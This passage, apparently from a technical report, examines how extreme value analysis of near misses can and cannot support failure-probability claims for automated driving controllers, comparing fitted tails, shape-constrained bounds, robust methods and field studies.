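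Holding the scale fixed simplifies the arithmetic, but a real analysis estimates both parameters together. Their errors are linked, because a heavier tail with a slightly smaller scale can fit the observed excesses about as well as a lighter tail with a larger one. Profile likelihood accounts for this by finding, for each candidate failure probability, the best-fitting pair of scale and shape that would produce it. It then subtracts the log-likelihood of that pair from that of the best fit overall. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the largest failure probability for which twice this difference is at most 2.71.

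If the 200 excesses closely follow an exponential curve, this limit is about 2.3e-5, at a shape of 0.13 and a scale of 0.093 m. That is one-thirteenth of the pass/fail bound. The corresponding interval includes zero, because a shape of −0.1 is only 1.4 standard errors from the estimate and is enough to end the tail at the boundary of failure. The runs therefore cannot show whether the controller can fail.

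Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the shape of the tail. A tester who knew the tail was exponential could get an upper limit of 2.8e-6 from the same near misses, more than 100 times below the pass/fail bound. When the shape is unknown, the estimate is typically off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 17% for the normal model with the same number of runs. The estimated failure probability would be exactly zero in roughly 6% of campaigns on such a system.

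More data reduces the uncertainty slowly. With the scale again held at 0.1 m, it takes about 940 near misses, or 47,000 runs, to bring the two-standard-error value within a factor of ten of the estimate. That is still far fewer than the 3 million failure-free runs needed to support a claim of 1e-6 by counting. A fit also produces an estimate however little data there is. *Extreme Value Analysis*, a chapter of a US road-safety report, estimates one road departure in about 2 million drives from 117 drives along one stretch of motorway with no departures.

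### Where the tail begins

Raising the margin threshold includes more runs as near misses, which reduces the random error in the curve, but it also brings in ordinary runs that the limit theorem doesn't describe.

If the excesses below u follow a generalised Pareto curve with scale σ and shape ξ, then the excesses below any lower threshold v follow one with the same shape and with scale σ + ξ(u − v). The tester can therefore check the fit by refitting the curve at a series of thresholds and looking for the range where the estimated shape stays constant. The second check is that the average excess, σ/(1 − ξ), should change linearly with the threshold. In the example it should stay at 0.1 m if the shape is 0, and rise as the threshold falls if the shape is positive. The third check, the quantile-quantile plot, compares the ordered excesses with the values the fitted curve predicts for them.

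All three checks have little data where the extrapolation starts. If the tail is exponential, about 27 of the 200 near misses would fall below 0.8 m and one or two below 0.5 m. Estimates at neighbouring thresholds also share most of their runs, so they tend to agree whether or not the curve is right.

Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, show how much the estimated shape can depend on the threshold, using 154 flood peaks from the River Nidd in England. The estimate is about 0.5 at low thresholds, which implies a very heavy tail, and about −0.5 at high thresholds, which implies that floods have a limit not far above those on record.

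Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold and compare many of them on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua. Among the procedures that fit a generalised Pareto curve or an extension of it, the chosen thresholds range from 13.6 mm, with 663 excesses, to 53.1 mm, with 34. The estimated shapes range from 0.07 to 0.24. Even so, their estimates of the summer rainfall exceeded once in 100 years agree fairly well, at 108 to 125 mm. Procedures that assume a positive shape give estimates from 48 to 348 mm.

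The agreement among the first group is less reassuring for a safety claim, which requires the probability of exceeding a fixed level. One of those fits has a shape of 0.08 and a 100-year level of 109.5 mm, and another has a shape of 0.24 and a 100-year level of 124.6 mm. Extended to 200 mm, they give probabilities that differ roughly eightfold.

In Belzile and Davison's simulations, no procedure for choosing the threshold performs best for every distribution, and many return the threshold that keeps the most data. They conclude that there is usually no correct threshold, because the ordinary part of a distribution changes gradually into the tail. They also find that ignoring dependence between successive observations biases the estimated extreme levels strongly upwards. Independent simulated runs don't have this problem, but runs cut from one long recorded drive may have it.

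Using the shape's theoretical limit for a plausible distribution, instead of estimating the shape from the data, can make the extrapolation less accurate. For lognormal data, the limiting shape is 0. Belzile and Davison fitted the top 20% of a very large lognormal sample and got a shape of 0.28. The fitted curve put the level that one observation in 1,000 exceeds within 3% of its true value, while a curve with the limiting shape put it at about half its true value. The limit theorem justifies the family of curves, but the best-fitting shape at a practical threshold can differ noticeably from the limiting shape.

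### Why standard intervals miss too often

Standard confidence intervals for a fitted tail rest on two approximations. The first is that there are enough near misses for the estimates to follow a normal distribution, or for the profile likelihood cutoff of 2.71 to be accurate. This first approximation also requires a shape parameter above −0.5. The second is that the excesses over the threshold follow a generalised Pareto distribution exactly. A larger campaign improves the first approximation, but it improves the second only if the tester also moves the threshold closer to the worst margins.

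Normally distributed margins isolate the effect of the second approximation. Their limiting shape is 0, but the tail approaches it extremely slowly. Belzile and Davison fitted generalised Pareto curves to ten million excesses beyond each of three thresholds, which almost eliminates random error. The estimated shapes were −0.123 for the most extreme 10% of a normal distribution, −0.117 for the most extreme 5% and −0.088 for the most extreme 1%. These curves match the normal tail very well down to about one excess in 10,000, but further out they fall too fast. If the true failure probability is 1e-6, the 10% and 5% fits give between 1e-7 and 2e-7 and the 1% fit gives about 5e-7, so all three make the system look safer than it is. The 1% fit has the smallest error, but in a campaign of 10,000 runs its threshold leaves only 100 near misses and a standard error of about 0.09 for the shape.

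Murphy and colleagues measured how often nominal 95% intervals contain the true value. They drew 500 data sets from each of two distributions and estimated the levels that one observation in n, in 10n and in 100n exceeds, where n is the size of the data set. One distribution was normal, with n = 2,000. The other, with n = 1,000, had an exact generalised Pareto tail beyond a threshold that the method had to find. The standard intervals come from repeatedly simulating new excesses from the fitted curve and refitting the curve to them. The wider intervals also repeat the choice of threshold on resampled data.

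| Estimated level | Normal data, standard | Normal data, threshold choice included | Exact Pareto tail, standard | Exact Pareto tail, threshold choice included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded once in n | 75% | 87% | 83% | 95% |
| Exceeded once in 10n | 62% | 81% | 80% | 95% |
| Exceeded once in 100n | 51% | 76% | 79% | 94% |

When the tail has the assumed form, allowing for the choice of threshold restores the coverage but makes the intervals about 50 to 60% wider. For normal data, it restores only part of the lost coverage. Murphy and colleagues suggest that for such data, no threshold is extreme enough at realistic sample sizes to remove the bias. The last row corresponds to claiming a failure probability of 1e-6 from 10,000 runs.

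Other results also separate the two approximations. *Estimation and Inference about Tail Features with Tail Censored Data* (2020) finds that maximum likelihood intervals for the level exceeded once in 1,000 observations miss the true value much too often when they use fewer than 250 tail observations. In the same simulations, intervals that treat the number of tail observations as fixed, instead of assuming that it grows without limit, keep their coverage. They account for having few near misses but still assume the form of the tail. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) reports that profile likelihood is often adequate for block extremes and tolerates mild errors in the model. Results from threshold excesses can be badly biased, though more refined approximations may help at moderate sample sizes. Blocking may therefore offer some protection, even though it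 wastes data.

### Intervals that allow for the wrong form

A confidence interval can explicitly account for the second approximation if the tester specifies how far the tail may be from its limiting form. *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (Sasaki and Wang, 2022) constructs such intervals for heavy tails, which have a positive shape parameter. It uses Hill's estimator, which estimates the shape by averaging the logarithms of the ratios of the largest observations to a threshold.

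Their first result limits how short an interval can be on average if it must have correct coverage for every distribution whose tail departs from an exact power law by no more than a stated amount. Its average length cannot be less than a constant multiple of the largest bias that the departure can cause. The shortest standard interval ignores that bias, so it must lack correct coverage for some of these distributions.

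The corrected interval adds the worst-case bias to the usual allowance for random error. With k tail observations and an estimated shape ξ̂, it extends on each side of the estimate by

(1.96·ξ̂ + B) / √k, where B = A/(1 + r).

A sets the size of the permitted departure from a power law, and r sets how quickly that departure shrinks further out in the tail. Setting B to zero gives the standard interval.

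Sasaki and Wang tested both kinds on simulated data with true shapes of 0.5 and 1, three degrees of departure from the power law (one of them zero), and sample sizes of 250, 500 and 1,000. They also tested a second corrected version that combines the intervals from a range of thresholds. The nominal coverage was 95% throughout.

| Quantity | Standard interval | Corrected intervals |
|---|---|---|
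| Shape | 51% to 92% | 86% to 99% |
| Level exceeded once in 100 observations | 78% to 93% | 93% to 99% |

The basic corrected intervals were between 1.6 and 2.5 times as long as the standard ones. More data sometimes made the standard intervals worse. With a true shape of 1 and a moderate departure from the power law, their coverage of the shape fell from 88% with 250 observations to 81% with 500 and 73% with 1,000, because the intervals shrank faster than the bias did.

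These tests were also fairly easy. A sample of 1,000 has about ten observations beyond the level exceeded once in 100, so the estimate hardly has to extrapolate. Claiming a failure probability of 1e-6 from 10,000 runs requires much more extrapolation, because such a failure is expected once in a million runs, or 100 times the sample size.

For a safety claim, the corrected interval has two further limitations. It covers only positive shapes, but the shape of a margin's tail could have either sign. Hill's estimator also needs positive data that grow towards the extreme, so the tester has to subtract each margin from some constant. Sasaki and Wang, for example, subtract low birth weights from 4 kg. Hill's estimate changes with the constant, so the tester also has to defend that choice.

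The more serious difficulty is finding A and r. Estimating them from the data requires further assumptions about the tail, and Sasaki and Wang note that the interval then loses its guarantee across the whole class. They instead use a rule of thumb, taking r from a standard family of distributions and choosing A so that the bias is at most 10% of the estimated shape. This worked well in most of their simulations, with the lowest coverage where the tail departed most from a power law. If an engineer could justify A and r from knowledge of the system, the upper end of the interval would be an approximately valid bound for large samples. Without that justification, it remains an estimate with a more realistic error bar, and a tester who wants a guarantee has to stop assuming a specific curve and take the worst case over a wider class of tails.

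## Bounds that hold for every tail of a given shape

If the class includes every possible tail, the margins cannot improve on counting. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) derives the rule of three again, from an improved version of Markov's inequality, a textbook bound based on the mean. A useful class must therefore exclude some tails. The mildest restrictions limit only the tail's general shape, without giving a formula for it.

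### Convex tails

Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, assume only that the density is convex beyond a threshold. A convex tail can flatten, but it has no bumps or sudden drops. Normal, lognormal, exponential and Pareto densities are all convex far enough out. Lam and Mottet find the convex tail that makes the event of interest most probable while still joining onto the observed part of the distribution.

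Three numbers describe the join at the near-miss threshold u. The probability of a margin below u is β, the density of the margins at u is η, and ν is the rate at which that density falls as the margin drops further. A convex curve never goes below its tangent, so at a distance x below the threshold the density is at least η − νx. This line reaches zero at x = η/ν. The triangle under it has area η²/(2ν), and at least that much probability must lie within η/ν of the threshold. If failure is further away than that, the failure probability is at most

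β − η²/(2ν).

The same three numbers can't give a tighter upper bound, because the density can follow the line almost to zero and then level off into a very low, very long plateau that puts the remaining probability past the point of failure. If the distance u to failure is less than η/ν, only part of the triangle counts, and the bound becomes β − ηu + νu²/2.

For an exponential tail with scale s, η is β/s and ν is β/s², so the triangle contains half the tail and the bound is β/2. In the example from the previous section, 200 of 10,000 runs had margins below 1 m, so β is 0.02 and the convex bound is 0.01. The scale was 0.1 m. This bound is 33 times the pass/fail bound of 3.0e-4 from the same runs, and 11,000 times the 9.1e-7 given by the exponential curve. Allowing for errors in β, η and ν would raise it further.

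*A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (Bai, Lam and Zhang, 2023) derives how this excess grows. For light tails, the ratio of the bound to the true probability approaches ½eˣ when failure lies x scale units beyond the threshold, for x of at least 1. The bound is tighter for heavy tails, because they actually have long plateaus. For a Pareto tail with shape parameter 1, extrapolating to twice the threshold gives a bound only 1.5 times the true probability.

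Moving the threshold closer to failure reduces β, but β/2 falls below 3.0e-4 only when β is below 6e-4. That leaves about six near misses, too few to estimate a density and its slope.

A better method would not help much, because the faulty twin can have a convex tail too. If we add to any convex tail a very low density that declines in a straight line over a huge range of negative margins, the sum is still convex. Nearly all the added runs fail, and a campaign is as likely to miss them as before. The impossibility argument for arbitrary systems therefore applies almost unchanged. Knowing how negative the margin can get makes little difference. For example, if the threshold is 1 m and margins can't go below −9 m, an added density that falls in a straight line from the threshold to zero at −9 m still puts 81% of its probability on failures.

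Convexity is more useful for bounding the probability of a bounded interval, since a convex density can't peak inside one. Lam and Mottet tested this on 100 samples of 200 lognormal values each, with a threshold of 3.1. They estimated the three numbers by smoothing the data and obtained confidence limits by resampling. They also fitted a generalised Pareto curve for comparison.

| Interval | True probability | Convex method: mean limit | Convex method: coverage | Fitted curve: mean limit | Fitted curve: coverage |
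|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 2.1e-3 | 1.0e-2 | 94% | 3.9e-3 | 62% |
| 6 to 7 | 1.2e-4 | 4.3e-3 | 100% | 5.5e-4 | 51% |
| 9 to 10 | 3.5e-6 | 2.3e-3 | 100% | 1.0e-4 | 37% |

Both methods have a nominal confidence level of 95%. With 200 observations and none in the interval, counting gives a limit of 1.5e-2. The convex limits are 1.4 to 6 times lower, but still up to 660 times the true value. Safety claims do not benefit from this reduction, because failure covers every margin below zero and so has no lower endpoint to limit the plateau.

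Bai and colleagues add information from beyond the threshold, such as limits on averages or on the fraction of data below each point. They drew 200 samples of 500 values from each of three distributions (gamma, lognormal and Pareto) and bounded the probability that a value falls between the 99th and 99.5th percentiles, which is 0.005.

| Assumption about the tail | Gamma: mean limit / truth | Lognormal: mean limit / truth | Pareto: mean limit / truth |
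|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 16.6 | 20.9 |
| Decreasing density | 5.4 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| Convex density | 3.1 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Generalised Pareto curve | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The shape-based limits covered the truth in at least 99.5% of repetitions. The fitted curve covered it in at least 97% for this interval, but in only 65% to 83% for an equally probable interval starting at the 90th percentile. Counting the values in this interval would give a valid limit averaging about 2.8 times the truth, which is lower than all three convex limits. For the interval starting at the 90th percentile, the convex limits are 1.7 to 2.2 times the truth, lower than the limit from counting. Bai and colleagues recommend the fitted curve to someone who mainly needs the order of magnitude, and the shape-based limit to someone who needs correct coverage.

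*Shape-Constrained Distributional Optimization via Importance-Weighted Sample Average Approximation* (2024) extends the approach to the joint density of ten variables. It obtains upper limits on the probability of an event that ten million samples would typically miss (the true probability is 2.07e-8).

### Log-concave distribution functions

To improve on counting, an assumption has to rule out the long plateau. Let F(x) be the probability that a run's margin is at most x, and suppose that ln F is concave. Dümbgen, Kolesnyk and Wilke (2015), in *Bi-Log-Concave Distribution Functions*, study distributions for which both ln F and ln(1 − F) are concave, but a bound on failures needs only the condition on F. Since 1 m is midway between 0 and 2 m, concavity means that

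ln F(1) ≥ ½ ln F(0) + ½ ln F(2),

which rearranges to

F(0) ≤ F(1)² / F(2).

Equivalently, F(0)/F(1) is at most F(1)/F(2). With each metre closer to failure, the proportion of runs that get that close must fall by at least as large a factor as it did over the previous metre.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 runs have margins below 2 m and 10 have margins below 1 m. The last metre thinned the runs by a factor of 100, so the next must do so at least as strongly, which suggests a failure probability of at most 1e-5. A valid bound also has to allow for chance in both counts. With 97.5% confidence, F(1) is at most 1.84e-3, and with 97.5% confidence, F(2) is at least 0.0942. Both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, and they give

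F(0) ≤ (1.84e-3)² / 0.0942 ≈ 3.6e-5.

This is about 8 times lower than the pass/fail bound. It needs no large-sample approximation, provided the tester chose the two thresholds in advance.

For thresholds a and b with a below b, the bound is F(a) · (F(a)/F(b))^(a/(b−a)). In the example with 200 near misses below 1 m, about 27 would fall below 0.8 m if the tail is exponential. These two counts give a limit of 1.0e-5, which is nearly 30 times lower than the limit from counting and less than half the 2.3e-5 from the generalised Pareto fit. It is lower than the fit's limit because the bound rules out positive shape parameters, which the fit allowed.

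A tester who wants to pick thresholds after seeing the data can use a confidence band that covers all of F at once, as Dümbgen and colleagues do. However, the standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov band has the same fixed 1.4% allowance as the earlier value-at-risk limits, and at the thresholds of 1 m and 2 m it gives a limit of 2.5e-3, which is worse than counting. Dümbgen and colleagues also describe bands that narrow in the tails.

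### Which systems log-concavity excludes

Log-concavity excludes every tail that thins more slowly as it approaches failure. These tails include all generalised Pareto tails with a positive shape parameter and the faulty twin, whose F stays level between its lowest ordinary margin and its failures. Log-concavity also excludes many mixtures of operating conditions. Dümbgen and colleagues found numerically that an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation loses this property once the means are about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

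An STL formula's tail may not be log-concave even when the tails of its parts are. The tail of "φ and ψ" is roughly the sum of the two parts' tails, because a low margin in either part is enough. Suppose the probability of a low margin for φ is 0.1 at 2 m, 1e-3 at 1 m and 1e-5 at zero, while for ψ it is 4e-4, 2e-4 and 1e-4. Both tails are log-concave, but their sum isn't, because φ dominates at 2 m and ψ at zero. A typical campaign of 10,000 runs would have 1,004 margins below 2 m and 12 below 1 m, which gives an upper limit of 4.6e-5 on the failure probability, although the true value is 1.1e-4. Bounding the two parts separately and adding the results would avoid this error, but ψ would have only 4 margins below 2 m and 2 below 1 m, so its bound would be worse than one from counting failures. For "φ or ψ", both parts must have low margins, so if they are independent, their distribution functions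 multiply and the result is still log-concave.

The assumption also depends on the scale used for the margin. On the earlier log-like scale, ln(1 + m), the thresholds of 1 m and 2 m become 0.69 and 1.10, and the same counts give a limit of 2.2e-6 instead of 3.6e-5. Log-concavity on that scale is a stronger assumption because it implies log-concavity in metres, but the converse does not hold. A tester must therefore justify both the scale and the shape.

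*Bi-s∗-Concave Distributions* (2020) relaxes the condition to admit slower tails. In the version relevant here, F raised to the power −κ must be convex, for a positive number κ that the tester supplies. This allows generalised Pareto tails with shape parameters up to κ. The bound for the thresholds of 1 m and 2 m becomes

F(0) ≤ (2F(1)^(−κ) − F(2)^(−κ))^(−1/κ).

| Largest shape parameter allowed | Limit from 10 and 1,000 low margins |
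|---|---|
| 0 (log-concave) | 3.6e-5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1e-4 |
| 0.2 | 2.1e-4 |
| 0.3 | 3.2e-4 |

The advantage over 3.0e-4 disappears by the time the shape reaches 0.3. Shapes of that size are common in other fields, and 200 near misses are only enough to estimate the shape to within about ±0.14.

Data can refute log-concavity but can't confirm it. If no log-concave function fits inside the confidence band, Dümbgen and colleagues reject the assumption at the stated confidence. If one does fit, so do many functions that aren't log-concave. In the example with φ and ψ, a third of campaigns would contain no failure, and a single failure would be weak evidence against the assumption. The impossibility argument also applies to any procedure that uses the runs to check the shape before applying the bound, so support for the assumption has to come from knowledge of how the system fails.

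### Distributions close to a fitted curve

Another option is to keep the fitted extreme value curve but guard against errors in it. *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) takes the worst case over a "ball" containing every distribution within a fixed divergence of the fitted one. A divergence measures how different two distributions are, and is zero only if they are identical. The most common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, where P is the candidate distribution's density and Q the fitted one's. Blanchet and Murthy also use the Rényi divergences, which have an order α above 1 and penalise large values of P/Q more heavily than KL does.

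Let q be the fitted failure probability and δ the radius of the ball. The worst distribution multiplies the fitted density by one constant for failures and by another for passes. Its failure probability p is the larger solution of

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = δ

for the KL divergence. For the Rényi divergence of order 2 it is

p = q + √(q(1 − q)(e^δ − 1)).

Blanchet and Murthy apply their method to block extremes, but it works equally well for single runs. With the earlier estimate of q = 9.1e-7, the formulas give the following limits.

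| Radius δ | Worst case, KL divergence | Worst case, Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2e-2 | 3.1e-4 |
| 0.01 | 1.6e-3 | 9.7e-5 |
| 0.001 | 2.2e-4 | 3.1e-5 |
| 0.0001 | 3.7e-5 | 1.0e-5 |

The bound can vary by three orders of magnitude, depending on the radius of the divergence ball and the order α of the Rényi divergence that defines it. Blanchet and Murthy prove that a KL ball (α = 1) around an exponential-type tail contains distributions with infinite means, however small the radius. They therefore prefer an α above 1, for which the worst-case tail's shape parameter is the fitted one multiplied by α/(α − 1), or doubled when α = 2.

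If the fitted tail ends before failure, no choice of radius helps. Any distribution that gives positive probability to an event with zero probability under the fitted curve is infinitely far from that curve, so it lies outside every ball. The previous section's exponential example produced such a fit in roughly 6% of campaigns. The robust limit would be zero in all of those campaigns, so they alone would exceed the 5% error rate that a valid bound allows.

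Blanchet and Murthy set α by judgement or to match the confidence interval for the shape, and estimate δ from the distances between neighbouring data points. For 48 yearly rainfall maxima from south-west England, their fitted 100-year level was 98.6 mm. With α = 2 and δ = 0.05, the worst case was about 132 mm. This is above the 106 mm estimate from a generalised Pareto fit but below 147 mm, the upper end of that fit's 95% interval.

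In a harder test, they drew 2,000 values from a heavy-tailed distribution and added 50 to every value above 5. They then estimated the level exceeded once in 1,000 observations. The usual 95% intervals lay far below the true level for most block sizes, while the robust limit stayed above it for every block size. They knew the mean was finite and used this to choose α. About 17% of the values lay beyond the jump, so it was clearly visible in the data, unlike a fault that has yet to appear. The test used only one data set, so it does not measure coverage.

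The bound now depends on the choice of radius, as it previously depended on the assumed tail formula. A KL ball around the fit with q = 9.1e-7 needs a radius of at least 3.7e-4 to include even one system that fails once in 10,000 runs. No estimate of δ can reliably detect a difference that small when it comes from a fault that never occurs in 37% of campaigns. The estimate compares the curve with the data only where data exist, but the claim depends on the curve's error below zero.

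A tester can calibrate a radius properly by centring the ball on the observed frequencies instead of on a fitted curve. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) describes two standard ways to do this for outcomes in K categories. The first bounds the probability that the true distribution lies outside the ball by (n + 1)^K · e^(−nδ), where n is the number of runs and δ is the radius. With 10,000 clean runs and the categories "pass" and "fail", 95% confidence requires δ = 2.1e-3. The failure probability is then at most 2.1e-3, which is seven times the limit from counting failures alone. Sorting the margins into ten categories raises the limit to 9.5e-3. The second uses a large-sample approximation and gives a limit of 1.9e-4 for two categories, but a system with a failure probability just above that would pass every run in 15% of campaigns, so the limit isn't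 valid at 95%. Any radius small enough to improve on counting has to be justified by something other than the data.

Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, shows that several standard balls of distributions inflate tail risk because they contain tails heavier than the one at their centre. Deo instead extrapolates a centre from less extreme data and uses a divergence that excludes heavier tails. For measures such as the average loss in the worst cases, the largest risk over the ball then grows at the same rate as the true risk as the cases become rarer. The proof assumes that the true tail follows extreme value theory and describes a limit, so it doesn't give a valid bound from 10,000 runs. Deo's ball also leaves out the heavier tails under which a controller with reassuring near misses could still fail too often.

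## Whether near misses and failures have the same causes

A tester who estimates a failure probability from near misses has to accept three premises, whichever curve or shape restriction the calculation uses:

- **Shared causes.** Failures come from the same process as near misses and differ from them only in degree.
- **Continuity at zero.** The distribution of margins runs smoothly from small positive values to negative ones.
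- **Depth.** The observed near misses lie far enough into the tail for the assumed form to hold from there to failure.

When margins are normally distributed, a fitted tail can be inaccurate because the data used to fit it don't reach far enough into the tail. A larger campaign with a stricter threshold reduces this error. But collecting more near misses doesn't help if failures have different causes, which is a realistic concern when the control loop includes a neural network.

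### A missed detection that skips the near misses

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary vehicle. It needs 25 m to stop, and its camera can first pick out the vehicle at 60 m. A neural network examines ten images per second, so the car travels 2 m between images. If the network misses the vehicle in the first k images, the car stops 35 − 2k metres short of it, and it collides if k is 18 or more.

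If the network has an independent 60% chance of missing the vehicle in each image, the number of runs falls by 40% with each further 2 m of lost distance. About 36 runs in 10,000 stop with less than 15 m to spare, and about one in 10,000 ends in a collision. Because this rate of decline stays the same all the way to collision, an exponential curve fitted to the near misses gives roughly the right collision probability.

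Now suppose the network recognises ordinary vehicles immediately, but one run in 10,000 involves something it never recognises, such as an overturned lorry. The failure probability is again 1e-4, but there are no near misses, because the car stops with the full 35 m to spare in 9,999 runs and doesn't brake at all in the other. Real networks probably fall between these cases. Consecutive images of the same object are nearly identical, so a network that misses the object once is likely to miss it again.

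The effect on a fitted tail can be large. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 runs had margins below 1 m, and the fit gave a failure probability of 9.1e-7 with an upper limit of about 2.3e-5. Suppose the same controller also has a detection fault that leads straight to a collision in one run in 10,000. A test of 1,000 runs misses this fault 90% of the time, and a test of 10,000 runs misses it 37% of the time. If the test misses the fault, the near misses and the fit are unchanged. The true failure probability is then 1.0e-4, which is about 110 times the estimate and more than four times the upper limit, though the pass/fail bound of 3.0e-4 is still correct.

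Seeing the fault once doesn't fully correct the estimate. Adding one collision with a margin of −2 m to the 200 near misses raises the fitted shape parameter from 0 to about 0.2 and the estimate to about 5e-5, half the true value. If the tester excludes the collision as an anomaly, the estimate returns to 9.1e-7.

### Emergency braking and the opposite error

The premise of shared causes can also fail in the controller's favour. Suppose a car has 200 near misses below 1 m in 10,000 runs, with an exponential tail whose scale is 0.25 m. Then e^(−4), or 1.8%, of near misses become collisions, and the failure probability is 3.7e-4. If an emergency system brakes hard whenever the car is about to come within half a metre, and this prevents 99% of the collisions, the failure probability falls to 3.7e-6.

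About 173 of the 200 near misses never come within half a metre, so they are the same with or without the emergency system. A curve that depends mainly on them still gives about 3.7e-4, which is 100 times too high. Counting 10,000 clean runs would have given a lower figure. The overestimate could lead a developer to reject a good controller, but it doesn't lead to a false safety claim.

Moving the threshold to half a metre may replace this error with a more dangerous one. The fit then uses only the 27 or so runs in which the emergency system intervened. If hard braking bunches their margins just above zero, the fitted tail can end before it reaches zero, which implies that the car never crashes. The remaining collisions happen when the emergency system doesn't work, and the runs in which it worked can't show how often it fails.

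### Field data from human drivers

Road-safety researchers have tried extrapolating from near misses to crashes in real traffic, where they can compare their estimates with crash records. They score closeness to a crash using threat measures, such as time to collision, rather than STL formulas.

Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2018), in *TRUST-ME*, report a Swedish project that compared two such measures on about 250,000 km of driving by trained test drivers, mostly in Germany and Sweden. The measures were time to collision and the brake threat number, which is the deceleration needed to just avoid a collision divided by the most the car can achieve, taken as 9.82 m/s². At a value of 1, braking alone can barely prevent the collision. They kept the most threatening moments, at least 30 seconds apart, which gave about 130,000 values for the brake threat number and 140,000 for time to collision.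 They also checked the 600 most extreme values of each on video, because a sensor error there would distort the fit.

For comparison, they estimated from German accident statistics that an average driver causes one rear-end collision per 3.85 million km. Three automatic rules for choosing the threshold gave the following results.

| Measure and threshold | Values used | Fitted shape | Implied distance between rear-end collisions |
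|---|---|---|---|
| Brake threat number above 0.170 | 5,429 | 0.10 | 3 million km (90% interval 1.22 to 8.38 million) |
| Brake threat number above 0.190 | 3,477 | 0.13 | shorter than 3.85 million km, which is inside the interval |
| Brake threat number above 0.337 | 176 | −0.09 | far longer than 3.85 million km; the interval starts at 3.74 million |
| Time to collision below 2.43 to 2.48 s | 974 to 1,104 | −0.17 to −0.19 | no collision, ever |

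All three intervals for the brake threat number include the figure from the accident statistics. The time-to-collision fits rule out rear-end collisions, even at the pessimistic end of their intervals. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson had found in 2016, on a smaller set of drives, that a measure tied to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable was more robust than one tied to the collision itself.

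The likely reason is that encounters with the same time to collision can differ greatly in danger. If the vehicle ahead travels at a constant speed, the required deceleration is the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision. With two seconds left, a car closing at 2 m/s has to brake at only 0.5 m/s², while one closing at 20 m/s has to brake at 5 m/s². The most extreme times to collision in the field data came mainly from slow traffic, where stopping is easy, so they contain little information about serious encounters. However, Nilsson and colleagues point to other research in which time to collision predicted head-on collisions during overtaking well, probably because the danger there depends on the time left to complete the manoeuvre.

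The agreement with accident statistics is encouraging but not a strict test. The comparison figure describes average drivers, and rested professionals should do better, so nobody knows the true rate for these drivers. Even at the average rate, 250,000 km would produce only 0.06 collisions. The intervals are also wide enough to include quite different rates.

Nilsson and colleagues calculate that the fit with the highest threshold supports a claim of at least 3.74 million km between collisions. Supporting that claim by counting would take 11.2 million km of collision-free driving, 45 times the distance they used. With the lowest threshold, the 95% claim is 1.22 million km, and counting would take about 15 times the distance they used. Both comparisons assume that the fitted curve is right.

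The differences between thresholds resemble the emergency-braking example. Extrapolating from moderate threats gives a higher collision rate than extrapolating from the most severe ones, and the most severe values lie close together, well below 1. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that the tail contains two distributions, because drivers respond better in dangerous situations than their ordinary driving would indicate. They expect a smaller difference in automated vehicles, but think some could remain if separate parts of the software handle normal driving and collision avoidance.

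They also acknowledge that the shared-causes premise has limits, since the method accounts only for causes that show up in the threat measure. For human drivers, short following distances and inattention show up in it, but a heart attack probably doesn't. For automated vehicles, late detection shows up, but the failure of a single control unit in a system with backups doesn't.

### Evidence from automated systems

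There is much less evidence on automated driving. Åsljung's earlier thesis on the same field data listed three open questions: whether the method works for collisions other than rear-end ones, how sensor errors affect it, and whether it remains valid when a machine drives.

*On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) examines the last question in simulation, using adaptive cruise control with emergency braking. The proposed monitor fits a tail distribution to near-collisions across a fleet and withdraws the software if the estimated collision rate is too high. It stopped unsafe versions much sooner than a monitor based on actual collisions. Even a rough estimate is useful as an early warning, because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed one, but a claim that the software is safe enough to release needs stronger evidence.

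In *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, Morando used the brake threat number to compare car following with and without cruise control on a small public data set. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to field data from Volvo cars. They chose the threshold by balancing several criteria and estimated the mean time between failures, with confidence intervals. They aim to base deployment decisions on limited test data. Their intervals also depend on the assumption that future collisions will follow the fitted curve.

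### A neural driver whose near misses did not predict its crashes

The traffic study by Liu and colleagues contains a more direct test of neural networks, although that wasn't its purpose. They simulated the morning peak hour at five signal-controlled intersections in Leeds, five times each, using two models of driver behaviour: one that follows fixed rules and a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They fitted a tail distribution to the lowest times to collision, extrapolated it to zero and compared the predicted crash rates with police records for 2021 to 2023.

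| Source of the prediction | Intersections where it fell within the 95% interval for the real crash rate |
|---|---|
| Neural model's near misses, one fit per simulated hour, then averaged | 5 of 5 |
| Neural model's near misses, all five hours pooled into one fit | 3 of 5 |
| Rule-based model's near misses | 0 of 5 |
| Crashes that occurred in the neural simulation | 0 of 5 |

Continuity failed for the rule-based model, whose lowest times to collision came in separate clusters with gaps between them. At four of the five intersections, the fitted shape parameter was below −1, where maximum likelihood is unreliable, and every prediction was zero. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model's default settings caused this, since earlier studies got usable predictions after tuning the same model to local traffic.

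The neural model's perfect score was easy to achieve because the target intervals are wide, as the police recorded only between one and eight crashes per intersection in three years. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every intersection would also have scored 5 of 5. Pooling the data, which should have made the fits more stable, reduced the prediction at one intersection from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01.

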